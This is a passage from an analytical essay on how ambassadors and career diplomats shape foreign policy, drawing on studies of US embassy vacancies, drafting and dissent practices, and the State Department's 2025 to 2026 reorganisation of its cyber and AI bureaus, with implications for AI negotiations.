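An acting chief of mission has the same legal powers as an ambassador and usually many years of experience, but gets less done. In a 2023 working paper on influence in the foreign policy bureaucracy, Malis argues that acting chiefs are weak largely because everyone expects them to be. White House aides won't spend time on someone who can't get things done, other departments see no point in trading favours with them, and acting chiefs, knowing this, ask for less. A presidential appointment changes these expectations by signalling to everyone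 that the appointee should be taken seriously.

The typical ambassadorial vacancy is fairly short, with a median of 98 days across 2,661 vacancies. The mean is 149 days because a few posts stayed empty for years. Security vetting and the approvals every candidate needs delay appointments, and the State Department brings ambassadors home on schedule even if no successor is ready.

Malis searched the records of 3.2 million diplomatic cables from 1973 to 1979 for signs of weakness during vacancies. Embassies sent about 2 percent fewer cables overall during a vacancy, a difference that could be due to chance. Cables on substantive subjects such as economics and politics fell by about 3 percent, and classified cables of all kinds fell by 6 or 7 percent. Routine administrative traffic hardly changed. An acting chief therefore seems to keep the embassy running but argue less with Washington.

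These effects are small, and the cable study doesn't use the three-year schedule, so it is more open to the objection that posts fall vacant at quiet times. Classification is also partly a tactic, because a higher classification gets a cable in front of more senior readers, according to one former ambassador. Some of the missing classified cables may therefore have been ordinary reports that an ambassador would have given a higher classification.

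The difference in access to the president is much larger. Presidential diaries from 1946 to 1990 record nine meetings with acting chiefs of mission, seven of them while the president was visiting the country where they served. Malis estimates that presidents had about 1,500 meetings and calls with ambassadors over the same period. Adjusting for the roughly 11 percent of embassies run by acting chiefs, he calculates that a president was over 20 times more likely to meet an ambassador than an acting chief. Malis admits that presidents may have had less to discuss with countries where the post was vacant, but this is very unlikely to explain so large a difference.

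Malis then uses the schedule again to test whether a vacancy reduces the attention the president gives a country. He combines four measures into an index: mentions in written presidential orders, visits by the president or the foreign leader, and new signatures in two collections of international agreements. From 1981 to 2016, a vacancy was most likely 36 months after an ambassador arrived. Attention was lowest at 35 to 37 months and then recovered.

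This is his most direct evidence on whether diplomats produce agreements, but it is still quite indirect. He doesn't report the effect on agreements separately, so the fall in the index could come mostly from cancelled visits or fewer presidential orders. The signing dates include extensions and amendments as well as new agreements. Since attention recovers within months, some vacancies may only have delayed a signature until the new ambassador arrived. Even a clear fall in signatures would not show whether the agreements were any good.

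### Career and political ambassadors

Malis's 2021 results seem to come mainly from career ambassadors. The chance of a dispute rose by 0.7 percentage points three years after a career ambassador arrived, compared with 0.2 points for a political appointee, which is indistinguishable from zero. A difference makes sense because an embassy may lose more when a career ambassador leaves. Career ambassadors know which official in Washington can unblock a decision, and many have served in the region before.

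But the schedule is a poor guide to when political appointees leave. A career ambassador's arrival raised the chance of a turnover three years later by 31 percentage points, and a political appointee's by only 9. Dividing as in the invented example gives about 2 extra disputes per 100 turnovers for both kinds of ambassador. For exports, the same division suggests a loss of about 9 percent when a career ambassador leaves and 23 percent when a political one does. The 23 percent is far too uncertain to rely on, but these figures don't show that political ambassadors matter less. Malis found a similar pattern when he split the sample and tried other methods. He also warns that career diplomats may serve in countries where an ambassador makes more difference.

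Career and political ambassadors get different countries. A statistical analysis described in The Conversation found that career officers often went to less developed countries that traded less with the United States. In The Foreign Service Journal in 2024, Scherer, a researcher at the foreign policy group fp21, and Spokojny, a former diplomat, reported that career diplomats held most ambassador posts, but that the countries they served in produced less than 20 percent of the world's GDP outside the United States, a share that had been falling for decades.

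Scherer and Spokojny acknowledge that GDP is a crude measure of a diplomat's importance. China's economy is so large that a single appointment in Beijing can change the figure substantially, and a poor country can matter a great deal in a crisis. Their total also omits the American missions to the United Nations, NATO and the European Union, which political appointees usually lead too. If anything, this makes the finding more relevant to AI, since AI negotiations involve these same governments and organisations.

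The American system is unusual. *The Politicization of Diplomacy* (Niklasson and Jezierska, 2024) compared the backgrounds of 669 ambassadors from seven countries who were in office in 2019. It separated political appointees with no diplomatic experience from "politically connected professionals", who came from outside the foreign ministry but had relevant experience or training.

| Country | Career diplomats (%) | Politically connected professionals (%) | Political appointees (%) |
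|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Denmark | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| Spain | 88 | 11 | 1 |
| Sweden | 87 | 10 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| Mexico | 83 | 8 | 9 |
| United States | 65 | 2 | 33 |

Most of the seven governments that appoint ambassadors from outside the diplomatic service usually choose people who already know the work. The United States almost never does. Niklasson and Jezierska also compared living conditions at each post on a scale from 0 (no hardship) to 1 (the most hardship). Political appointees averaged 0.23 and career diplomats 0.40, which suggests that some of the political appointments were rewards. The pattern didn't hold everywhere. Denmark's only political appointee, for example, was in Burkina Faso. One year of data can't show whether any of this affected policy. The share of American ambassadors who are career diplomats has since fallen much further.

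It is harder to establish whether political ambassadors do the job worse than career diplomats. Niklasson and Jezierska cite earlier research that rated the political reporting from political ambassadors' embassies 10 percent lower on average. Much of this kind of evidence comes from the State Department's own inspectors. According to an article on Good Authority, a political science site, career diplomats may score better because they understand the department's culture, without achieving more abroad. I think this objection is reasonable, because an inspector can judge whether a report is thorough and well sourced more easily than whether it helped to settle a dispute.

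Political appointees can also have an advantage over career diplomats if they know the president personally. A host government that wants a quick answer may prefer an ambassador who can telephone the president, and Malis quotes Halperin and Clapp's view that a senior official's influence depends above all on their relationship with the president. A 2023 study by Goldfien, another political scientist, finds value in an ambassador's familiarity with the president. Malis thinks this familiarity matters because ambassadors work far from where the president makes decisions. An ambassador who knows him well could guess what he would accept, and foreigners would have more reason to believe the guess.

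Closeness is less obviously useful in a minister who advises the president every day, and leaders often appoint outsiders to these jobs. Malis's 2024 study, whose theory also covers ministers, includes data on 58 countries from 1963 to 2021. Leaders from dovish parties were more than twice as likely as leaders from hawkish ones to choose a minister from another party or none. Both kinds of leader did so less often as re-election approached. The pattern was clearer for defence ministers than for foreign ministers. These findings only describe whom leaders choose, so we can't infer from them whether the ministers then changed any policy.

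In an AI negotiation, an old friend of the president may be the better envoy if the other government doubts that the president will keep his word. The friend will probably need help from a career negotiator and an engineer if the delegations can't agree on what counts as a dangerous system.

### From embassies to AI negotiations

Malis's studies cover US embassies, and mostly US relations with one other government at a time. He is cautious about applying his findings to other countries. Few rotate their ambassadors as fast as the United States or leave such long gaps between them, so researchers would need a different natural experiment to study, say, Japan. His theory also assumes a government with so many foreign interests that its leaders must delegate most of them.

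That assumption fits some parts of AI diplomacy much better than others. Leaders and their closest aides are likely to handle talks between Washington and Beijing, and the effects Malis measures come mostly from countries that presidents rarely think about. An American ambassador in Nairobi or Kuala Lumpur may have more influence. For instance, the United States might ask its embassies to win over undecided governments before the UN General Assembly votes on an AI resolution. An ambassador might get an hour with the foreign minister, while an acting chief would see a deputy. Enough of these meetings could change which governments support a text, but probably not much of its wording.

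In multilateral talks such as climate conferences, the size and experience of a delegation would be more natural measures than the presence of an ambassador. A state with two delegates can't follow five meetings at once, and may first see an important clause after the others have agreed on it. But counting delegates brings back the original problem, because rich states send more people, and so do states that care most about the subject or expect to win. If large delegations did better, their size might have helped, or it might only reflect their governments' money and determination.

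A convincing study would need a delegation's staff to change for reasons unrelated to the talks. Staff rotation at the missions in Geneva might provide this, if experienced negotiators left on a fixed schedule while the bargaining continued. The share of a delegation's demands that appear in the final text would be a poor measure of its skill, because a delegation that asks for very little will usually get it. A better measure would compare the text with what the same state could have expected from a less experienced delegate, but nobody can observe that directly.

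AI agreements are also hard to study statistically because there are so few of them. Malis had data on over 6,000 country-years and could still estimate the effect on disputes only roughly. The collections of agreements he used contain mainly binding ones, so a similar study of AI would miss most summit declarations and statements of principle. Researchers could get more data by studying single amendments or paragraphs, but they would then need to know who proposed each one, and delegations often keep that private.

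Malis's estimates are also risky to apply to the United States in 2026, when nearly half of its ambassador posts were vacant. He suggests that his results on attention are a lower bound for the longer vacancies that follow a change of president, since the acting chiefs have to cope for longer. This may be right for any one embassy, but he measures how much attention a country gets compared with others, and the president's time is limited. When one ambassador leaves, some of that time may go to a country that still has one. If half the posts are empty, the countries without ambassadors can't all lose attention to each other, so multiplying the effect of one vacancy by the number of vacancies could greatly overstate the total effect.

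## How career officials affect policy, from documents, fieldwork and interviews

Researchers read declassified papers, interview officials and sometimes take jobs in foreign ministries to learn who wrote a clause or what a president heard before approving it. Statistical studies can't show this, though they can show that relations suffer when an ambassador leaves. Researchers have documented many ways in which officials influence policy, but cases where this influence clearly changed an international agreement are harder to find.

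### Drafts and options

The person who writes the first draft has the most influence on subjects the leader knows little about. Mark Palmer, a career diplomat who wrote speeches for Henry Kissinger, gives an example in *Wordsmithing in the Fires of Olympus* (2015), published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories. He remembered Kissinger saying that only China, the Soviet Union, the nuclear balance, Japan, Western Europe and NATO mattered, which Palmer privately thought was wrong. As Secretary of State, Kissinger ended up giving many speeches on subjects he knew nothing about, and he told Palmer to find the best thinking on each. Palmer usually learned the subject of a speech well in advance, so he had time to choose whose ideas went into the draft, though Kissinger could still strike out anything he disliked.

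Officials also choose which options a leader sees. Kissinger joked in his memoirs that a typical options paper offered only one real choice, the present policy, alongside nuclear war and surrender. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War, describe a less extreme case from November 1964, when a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, set out three options: carry on as before, bomb North Vietnam heavily at once, or increase the pressure gradually while staying ready to talk. Bundy favoured gradual pressure, and the bombing campaign that President Johnson began in 1965 looked much like it, though Johnson was cautious about Vietnam and might have chosen the middle course anyway. Bundy was an appointee rather than a career diplomat, but anyone who writes an options paper can put a favoured choice between two unattractive ones.

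### Clearance and shared editing

The offices concerned normally have to approve a foreign minister's speech before the minister gives it. Iver Neumann, a Norwegian scholar of diplomacy, wrote such speeches on the planning staff of Norway's foreign ministry and described the work in his book *At Home with the Diplomats*. He wanted to know why most of the speeches sounded the same and were so little tailored to their audiences. According to a 2013 review in The Foreign Service Journal, he concluded that a speech's main purpose was to confirm the ministry's identity and the working relations inside it. The whole ministry had to be able to support the text, so officials preferred to repeat what they had already agreed on.

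Requiring many offices to clear a text can block new ideas. Suppose ten offices must clear a speech on AI, and each has a 90 percent chance of accepting a new sentence. If they decide independently, the sentence has only about a 35 percent chance of surviving. Last year's wording will probably survive because all ten have accepted it before. An office can also keep a sentence out by delaying clearance until the minister has to speak.

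Diplomats do sometimes produce new policy. As an ambassador, Lucius Battle proposed short-term food agreements with Egypt, and Johnson accepted the idea. The title of an earlier article by Neumann, which asks why diplomats "never produce anything new", is therefore too strong as a general rule. But Battle could put an idea to Washington under his own name, while a ministerial speech needs many people's agreement. Neumann's fieldwork also covers only one ministry in a small country, and a speech is easier to fill with old phrases than a treaty on a new technology.

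Bland texts also have some value, because other governments can rely more confidently on a position that the whole ministry has accepted. A minister who announces a new policy without consulting anyone may have to withdraw it.

In international talks, delegations increasingly edit a shared document on their laptops and phones. For *Track-Change Diplomacy* (2019), Adler-Nissen and Drieschova watched European Union member states negotiate in this way and interviewed the participants. According to the paper, the technology lets people share a text easily, see every proposed change and receive the text immediately. Adler-Nissen and Drieschova argue that this can lead national capitals to lose control over negotiations, even though officials at home can follow each edit.

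Career officials probably have influence partly because drafts change quickly. Suppose twenty governments comment on a draft overnight, and the chair's staff send out a merged version at nine in the morning. A minister could read all the changes but would struggle to form a view on them by ten, so the official in the room has to decide which edits matter. The people who merge the comments probably gain influence as well, because they choose which of two conflicting phrases goes into the main text and which into a note. This advantage may be larger at the UN, where a small ministry might have nobody at home following the document.

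### Instructions, records and personal relationships

Diplomats have some freedom even when their instructions are clear. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary at the start of the First World War, recalled a visit from the American ambassador, Walter Hines Page, who sympathized with Britain. Washington had told Page to read out a long protest against British interference with neutral shipping. Page technically obeyed by reading it, but then said that he disagreed with it and suggested that he and Grey work out together how to answer it. Using this freedom reduced Page's influence at home, because President Wilson came to regard him as too pro-British and listened less to his advice.

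Career officials also keep the record of what governments have promised each other. In August 1970 a Soviet diplomat asked the United States to reaffirm the understanding that had ended the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to Kissinger's memoirs, a check of the files showed that the two governments had never completed a formal agreement. President Kennedy had offered not to invade Cuba on conditions that included inspections, which Fidel Castro refused. The Nixon administration reaffirmed the understanding anyway, and relied on it that autumn to object to a Soviet submarine base in Cuba. An official who knows such a file can tell a new leader which promises exist and how firm they are. If the ministry loses the file, or everyone who understands it, it may have only the other government's account to rely on.

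Long acquaintance with foreign leaders can matter even more. Llewellyn Thompson, a career diplomat, had spent five years as ambassador in Moscow and got on well with Nikita Khrushchev. On 27 October 1962, near the end of the missile crisis, Kennedy doubted that Khrushchev would withdraw his missiles from Cuba unless the United States removed its own from Turkey. Thompson disagreed, because he thought Khrushchev might settle for a promise not to invade, which would let him claim to have saved Cuba. The White House tapes recorded this exchange, so this account does not depend on anyone's memory. Kennedy publicly offered a promise not to invade, as Thompson had suggested, but he also secretly promised to remove the missiles from Turkey, so it is hard to say how much Thompson's judgement contributed to the settlement.

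Outsiders can be good at this work too. Leonard Woodcock, a former head of the American car workers' union, negotiated full diplomatic relations with China in 1978. ADST's *Diplomacy as an Instrument of Statecraft*, which otherwise harshly criticizes political appointments, praises him as a master negotiator.

### What diplomats tell presidents

Miles's law implies that diplomats will recommend softer policies than defence officials. *Informing the Leader* (Schub, 2022) tested this using 5,404 statements from memos to the president and from meetings the president attended. The statements come from 61 occasions, from the Eisenhower to the Carter administration, when the United States considered using force.

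Schub first sorted 475 passages by hand into those about an adversary's military strength, such as its weapons and troop positions, and those about its politics, such as its internal divisions, its resolve, or whether a battlefield victory would achieve anything lasting. A computer program learned which words were typical of each kind and then classified each agency's advice in each crisis. Schub also counted words that express uncertainty, such as "possibility" and "unpredictable". To compare policy recommendations, he read the documents himself and judged whether State or civilian Defense officials wanted more aggressive action.

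| What Schub measured | State Department | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Political content, from 0 (military) to 1 (political) | 0.64 | 0.51 (all other agencies) |
| Words expressing uncertainty | 5.6 percent | 5.0 percent (all other agencies) |
| Crises in which its officials were more aggressive | 15 | 18 (civilian Defense officials) |

In the remaining 28 crises, State and Defense recommended much the same thing. Schub concludes that "what you know depends on where you sit", but that an official's department does not predict how aggressive their advice will be.

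The difference in content was clear in 1969, after North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane. Defense officials compared air strikes with mining North Korea's harbours, while State officials discussed how the Soviet Union might react and how North Korea would respond to a diplomatic approach. The State officials' advice scored 0.89 for political content, compared with an average of 0.35 for the Defense Department and the military chiefs.

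The finding on uncertainty is weaker. A gap of six words in every thousand is small, and the margin of error nearly includes zero. Schub argues that the gap comes mainly from the subject matter, because counting troops is easier than judging a foreign leader's resolve. Diplomats can also recognise danger late. In November 1978 William Sullivan, the American ambassador in Tehran, sent a cable titled "Thinking the Unthinkable", which questioned whether the Shah of Iran could survive. The Shah fled about two months later.

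The result on aggressiveness challenges Miles's law but does not refute it. State and Defense differed in only 33 crises, too few to rule out that Defense tends to be the more aggressive side in up to about 70 percent of disagreements. Schub also studied advice that presidents heard in crises, when they were paying attention and could punish anyone who misled them. He accepts that diplomats posted abroad may have more distinctive preferences, which is what Malis found. He measured what advisers said but did not trace how presidents used it.

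In AI talks, a defence official might estimate how many advanced chips a rival country owns, while a diplomat judges whether its leaders would keep a promise to limit the chips' use. A president who hears from only one of them could misjudge the agreement.

### Whether the advice reaches the leader

Tyler Jost's book *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) examines why some governments start international crises that they then lose. Jost argues that leaders often miscalculate because their officials' knowledge never reaches them, or reaches them without being checked. *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025) reviews his theory, which depends on the links between a leader and the diplomatic, defence and intelligence agencies.

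| Design | Can officials reach the leader? | Can agencies check each other? | One of Jost's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes | India in its 2001–02 crisis with Pakistan |
| Siloed | Yes | No | Pakistan before the 1999 Kargil War |
| Fragmented | Seldom | Seldom | India before its 1962 war with China |

The Kargil case shows how a siloed system can fail by leaving diplomats without influence even when they are right. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved a plan to seize mountain positions in Indian-held Kashmir. Pakistani diplomats had reason to think other governments would not tolerate the move, but Sharif had no regular procedure for testing the army's claims against what the diplomats knew.

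Jost classified the arrangements in 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated systems were more likely to achieve their aims in crises they started, and the design of the system predicted success better than democracy did. He also compared crises under the same leader. Mao Zedong consulted his officials in the 1962 Taiwan Strait crisis but had cut himself off from them by the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, which went badly for China. Mao's personality alone does not easily explain the difference, though the Cultural Revolution had changed much else in China by then.

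Mastro objects that Jost sometimes treats information as something clear that officials simply have. In practice, agencies may all be unsure or interpret the same evidence differently. Leaders can also hear good advice and dismiss it because it conflicts with what they already believe.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate here, because leaders choose these systems. Jost finds that leaders shut officials out when they see them as a political threat, and a leader that suspicious might handle a crisis badly under any system. Jost's cases make his explanation plausible, but they concern decisions to risk war, and a government that organises its crisis meetings well could still negotiate a poor treaty.

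Casler and Jost (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, apply a similar idea to messages between governments, arguing that poor organisation on the sender's side can garble a message before the other government receives it. They use sources from six countries to compare India's negotiations with China in 1962, before India reformed its institutions, and with Pakistan in 1965, after the reforms. In AI talks, a foreign ministry might offer to compromise on inspections while the defence ministry, unaware of the offer, announces that inspections are unacceptable. The other government would then have to guess which ministry spoke for the leader.

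### Leaders who distrust their officials

Leaders who rely on their officials gain expertise but risk leaks, delay and disobedience. *Organizing Mistrust* (Tallo 2025) argues that leaders who see themselves as very different from the official establishment trust it less and try harder to control it. They may exclude career officials or replace them with loyalists. Doing either takes political strength, so weak leaders may have to tolerate officials they distrust.

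Tallo compares leaders in India, the United States and Turkey. Indira Gandhi at first insulated policy from India's officials, then politicised the bureaucracy as her position grew stronger. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan also took tighter control of Turkey's foreign policy institutions as he gained power. Richard Nixon kept decisions away from officials he expected to sabotage them, and used Kissinger's back channel for some of the most important talks. George H. W. Bush trusted his officials and included them in decisions.

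Manmohan Singh, India's prime minister from 2004 to 2014, generally worked well with officials but went around them on sensitive subjects. Excluding diplomats from a negotiation is therefore poor evidence that a leader distrusts them, since the leader may only think that including them would do too much political damage. A handful of leaders is too few to establish how common this is. Any test of the theory also needs evidence of distrust from before the exclusion began, because the exclusion cannot be used as evidence of its own cause.

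For *Career Public-Sector Employee Attitudes About Political Appointments*, Boyette (2024) interviewed 42 current and former career employees of the State Department to study how relying on political appointees affects the career staff beneath them. Her analysis suggests that constant turnover among outside leaders weakens employees' trust in both their leaders and the department. That could matter in a long negotiation, since an official who expects the next appointee to abandon a proposal has less reason to spend two years on it.

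Boyette did not intend her findings to apply to every agency. Unhappy employees also don't always leave or work badly. She cites a 2021 study in which nearly a third of Foreign Service officers said they were actively looking to leave, but current and former officers told her that similar warnings of an exodus appeared every five or six years and it didn't happen. Her interviews are better evidence of how staff feel about appointees than of how those feelings affect an agreement.

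### The dissent channel

The State Department created a formal channel for dissent in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Employees can use it to send policy objections to the department's leaders when ordinary routes have failed. The Policy Planning Staff, a small group that advises the Secretary of State, handles the messages. The department's rules have required a substantive reply, normally within 60 working days, and have forbidden retaliation.

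In April 1971, about twenty American officials in Dhaka sent a telegram protesting their government's silence over the Pakistani army's killing of civilians in what is now Bangladesh. Archer Blood, who headed the consulate, endorsed it. Nixon and Kissinger needed Pakistan's help to approach China and did not change their policy. Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats used the State Department's Dissent Channel to argue for a more forceful policy in Syria, including military strikes against the government. President Obama did not order the strikes.

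In July 2021, twenty-three employees of the US embassy in Kabul sent a cable warning that the Afghan government could soon collapse and urging a faster evacuation of Afghans who had worked with the United States. The White House announced evacuation flights the next day. Officials had already been planning the flights, so the cable probably did not cause the announcement, though it may have strengthened the case for moving faster.

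These examples suggest that formal dissent seldom reverses a policy to which a president is committed. But they are a poor sample. Dissent messages are confidential, and outsiders mainly hear about those that leak, often because the dispute is already bitter. A message that persuaded someone to correct a technical mistake might never become public. The channel is also slow for a negotiation. Sixty working days is about twelve weeks, too long for a diplomat who objects to a clause in the final week of talks.

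### Whether unelected officials should steer policy

Critics of career diplomats point out that nobody elected them. The New York Sun's *Gingrich's Gumption* quotes a complaint that the State Department suffers from "clientitis", meaning undue deference to other countries' reactions, and needs an "America Desk". Malis's theory partly supports this complaint, since he expects ambassadors to care more about their host country than the president does. If voters elect a president who promises to reject foreign inspections of AI companies, they can reasonably object to officials who keep putting inspections back into the draft agreement.

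The usual defence of career officials is that they inform policy and elected leaders decide it. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Role of Advisors* that leaders depend on advisers but also set up their decision-making to control advisers' influence. Schub's finding that State Department officials did not consistently press presidents to be less aggressive supports this defence a little.

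Informing a leader and steering one are hard to separate. If a president receives three options and two are absurd, the president formally decides, but the official who wrote the paper has already made much of the decision. An official who holds up a text until the conference is over influences the outcome without informing anyone. Officials' influence is easiest to defend when leaders can see what officials have done and reverse it, as they can with open advice and formal dissent but not with secret delay or misleading reports.

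If career diplomats were removed from the process, elected leaders still wouldn't control every clause. Somebody would have to define an AI incident, and if the foreign ministry didn't, the job would probably go to defence officials, a leader's aides or company lawyers, who are also unelected. Officials can also fail by staying silent. Canadian Global Affairs Institute's *In Defence of the Politician-Ambassador* (2023) describes how the foreign service, apparently by its own choice, was absent from important advice on Afghanistan, and how its department failed to produce a foreign policy review. The paper argues for appointing politicians as ambassadors, so its author had a reason to stress the career service's failings.

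### What memoirs and interviews cannot establish

Palmer, Grey and Kissinger all told their stories years later. People tend to remember the advice that turned out well, and a diplomat whose idea failed has less reason to write about it. Memoirs can also be deliberately misleading. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's posthumous book on the missile crisis, later admitted removing evidence that the missiles in Turkey were part of the deal. The book misled readers about the compromise for two decades.

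Even an honest participant sees only part of a negotiation. A delegate may believe that her speech changed the Russian position when the real cause was new instructions Moscow had sent the night before, and her Russian counterpart may have let her believe it. Interviews are more useful for learning things people never wrote down, such as why an office delayed a text or whom a delegation trusted. To establish that a diplomat changed the result, a researcher needs documents from the time and, ideally, evidence from both governments.

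Documents also have gaps, because officials write them for particular readers and governments decide which ones to release. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025) note in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics* that recent research has produced much richer data on individual officials but still neglects some groups.

Better records would help researchers trace how officials affect AI agreements. In *Digital Accountability can re-legitimate Multilateralism*, Cafiero proposes that international bodies publish successive drafts, agendas and any minutes once talks have ended and the risks have subsided. Researchers could then see when a definition entered the text and which objections changed it. They would still need the delegations' instructions to tell whether a diplomat thought of the wording or received it from the capital.

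## How foreign ministries organise and staff their technology work

Records of who drafted a clause are scarce, but organisation charts, budgets, audits and staff surveys are often public. They show which officials are responsible for AI, how many there are and how long they stay, but not who has influence. For example, the State Department's bureau for narcotics and law enforcement led the American side in negotiations on the cybercrime treaty that the United Nations adopted in 2024, according to *Cyber Diplomacy*, Latesha Love-Grayer's (2025) testimony to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. Anyone reading the department's chart would have expected its cyber bureau to lead.

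### The cyber bureau

The State Department took about ten years to decide where its cyber diplomats belonged. In 2018 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson proposed putting them in a bureau under the economic under secretary. His successor, Mike Pompeo, took the opposite approach, according to the national security website War on the Rocks, and in January 2021 he established a bureau to concentrate on security, but it never opened. The Arms Control Association had reported that it would have 80 staff, a budget of $20.8 million and a head who reported to the under secretary for arms control.

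Miles's law suggests why the location mattered. An economic under secretary would probably see AI mainly as something American companies want to export, while an under secretary for arms control would worry about how an adversary might use it. The two could easily write different instructions for the same negotiation.

The US Government Accountability Office criticised the State Department for planning a cyber bureau without consulting the other agencies involved, and for having no data to justify the design. The department then consulted them, studied its own skills gaps, and opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy in April 2022. The new bureau combined cyber security, telecommunications policy and internet freedom. Its head, who reported to the deputy secretary of state, was an ambassador-at-large, a diplomat who represents the country on a subject rather than in one place. The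 bureau had 108 positions and about $24 million a year, which is small for so large a department.

In January 2023 the US State Department created a special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The envoy reported directly to the Secretary of State and led most of the department's AI strategy, along with its work on quantum computing and biotechnology.

Much of the evidence that the cyber bureau worked well comes from State Department officials, who told the GAO that its rank had won it support from senior leaders and cut through bureaucracy. Other achievements, such as training, are easier to check. The bureau wanted a trained officer in every embassy by the end of 2024, and by March 2025 it had trained over 250 officers in cyber and digital policy. That is more than the number of American ambassador posts, but some of those officers have probably moved to other work, so the total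 doesn't show that the bureau met its target.

Love-Grayer also described problems with hiring, expertise and unclear roles. The cyber bureau and the human rights bureau both worked on free speech online, for instance, and the cyber bureau's work overlapped with the special envoy's on questions involving both AI policy and internet governance. She thought it was too early to say whether the cyber bureau was making measurable progress on its strategy. Before she testified, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he was reorganising the bureau.

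### The 2025 reorganisation

Rubio moved the cyber bureau from the deputy secretary to the economic under secretary, as Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025) reported. The department then split the bureau, sending its cyber security team to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats under the arms control under secretary and many of its internet freedom staff to the under secretary for public diplomacy. The department now has a bureau under the economic under secretary, as Tillerson had wanted, and another under the arms control under secretary, as Pompeo had wanted.

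On 11 July 2025 the US State Department began laying off 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service employees. CBS News reported that nearly 3,000 people were leaving, including those who left voluntarily. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the department's cyber bureau lost nine to eleven people. They held at most about a tenth of the bureau's 108 positions, but included five of the eight people who handled relations with particular countries and regions. The department also dismissed the official in charge of cyberspace security, subject to appeal, and reassigned the bureau's acting head.

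The special envoy's office lost all five of its civil servants. The department had told Congress that the cyber bureau would absorb the envoy's work, but FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* cites a source who said that most of the subject experts had lost their jobs. If so, the cyber bureau became responsible for AI without most of the people who understood it. The department also closed its office for science and technology cooperation, which had about 17 staff. Some of them had spent their last weeks handing over their work to colleagues elsewhere, then learned that the department was dismissing some of those colleagues too.

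More than four-fifths of the people the US State Department laid off were civil servants, who tend to stay in one field longer than Foreign Service officers. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the department had protected security, consular services and regional desks. The cuts therefore probably removed a larger share of its specialist knowledge than of its staff.

The US State Department formally launched the Bureau of Emerging Threats in March 2026. It has offices for cyber security, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment, according to ABC News' *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*. The table shows who is responsible for what, based on testimony by the arms control under secretary and on reports of where the department sent each team in 2025.

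| Subject | Office responsible | Senior official in charge |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related threats to national security | Bureau of Emerging Threats | Under secretary for arms control |
| Cyber security | Bureau of Emerging Threats, alongside the cyber bureau | Under secretaries for arms control and economic affairs |
| Internet governance, technical standards and the digital economy | Cyber bureau | Under secretary for economic affairs |
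| The former special envoy's work on AI and quantum computing | Cyber bureau, under the 2025 plan | Under secretary for economic affairs |
| Using AI to verify the ban on biological weapons | Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation | Under secretary for arms control |
| Exports of advanced chips | Bureau of Industry and Security | Outside the State Department, in Commerce |

For most of this period, the cyber bureau had no confirmed leader who could defend it. Its first ambassador-at-large left in January 2025, and the Senate confirmed the second, Adam Cassady, in August 2026. Matishak (2026), in *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear how much influence he would have over what remained of the bureau.

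Job titles can change without any change in responsibilities. In October 2026 the State Department sent a cable telling staff to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in emails, speeches and official titles, but not in legal language, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

### Arguments over the reorganisation

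Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary for arms control, made the administration's case to the Senate in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* (2026). He called the old State Department "sclerotic and slow moving" and said it had failed to anticipate how adversaries could turn new technology into weapons. He argued that it made sense to put security diplomacy and security aid under one official. His part of the department now includes counterterrorism, law enforcement and arms sales, and he expected to direct almost $9 billion of foreign aid.

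Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former officials who opposed the staff cuts, supported this part of the plan in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans for Reorganizing the State Department*. They argue that the arms control under secretary had always been too weak. Regional bureaus dominated the department, and presidents of both parties gave important negotiations to special envoys, who sometimes ignored the department's own experts. In 2024 the arms control under secretary also had the smallest personal staff of any policy under secretary, and the next smallest was almost 50 percent larger.

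Schwartz and Wier think that control over aid would give the under secretary more to bargain with. For example, Washington could offer a government military training in return for tighter controls on nuclear exports. It could presumably make a similar offer to win support for a rule on AI incidents. But they warn that funding and staff will matter much more than which bureaus the department merges.

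Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive that separating cyber security from digital policy was "a recipe for turf wars". He said foreign governments and companies had liked dealing with a single office. Another critic objected that cyber security is not an emerging threat, because it is already here.

Painter's objection seems strong for AI. A rule requiring governments to report AI incidents would involve both national security and technical standards, so two bureaus that report to different under secretaries would have to agree on the American position. If they couldn't, only the deputy secretary or the Secretary could decide. But the old arrangement also divided AI between two offices, so the reorganisation may have worsened this problem but didn't create it.

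There is little evidence about which side is right. The one concrete result DiNanno cited for the Bureau of Emerging Threats was an inspection of a Chinese research station in Antarctica, the first since 2012. He also credited the merged arms control bureau with completing five negotiations on civil nuclear cooperation. These are achievements, but DiNanno was defending his own department and didn't compare them with what the old bureaus would have done. The department did not disclose the new bureau's budget or staff numbers at the launch, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, so outsiders can't tell whether it has more people working on AI threats than before.

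In an NPR story, Kelemen (2025) described an AFSA survey of more than 2,100 diplomats in which 98 percent reported low morale and 86 percent said the administration's changes had affected their ability to advance American priorities. Like AFSA's 2026 survey, this one may overrepresent unhappy members. It is good evidence that many diplomats were angry, but weak evidence about AI negotiations because it covered every kind of diplomatic work.

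The US State Department can use its embassies to argue for American AI policy, though the diplomats who defend a policy abroad may have had no part in making it. In July 2026, the department sent diplomats around the world talking points on the backlash against the administration's attempts to control AI companies' models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech 'kill switch' talk*.

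### What happened after an earlier merger

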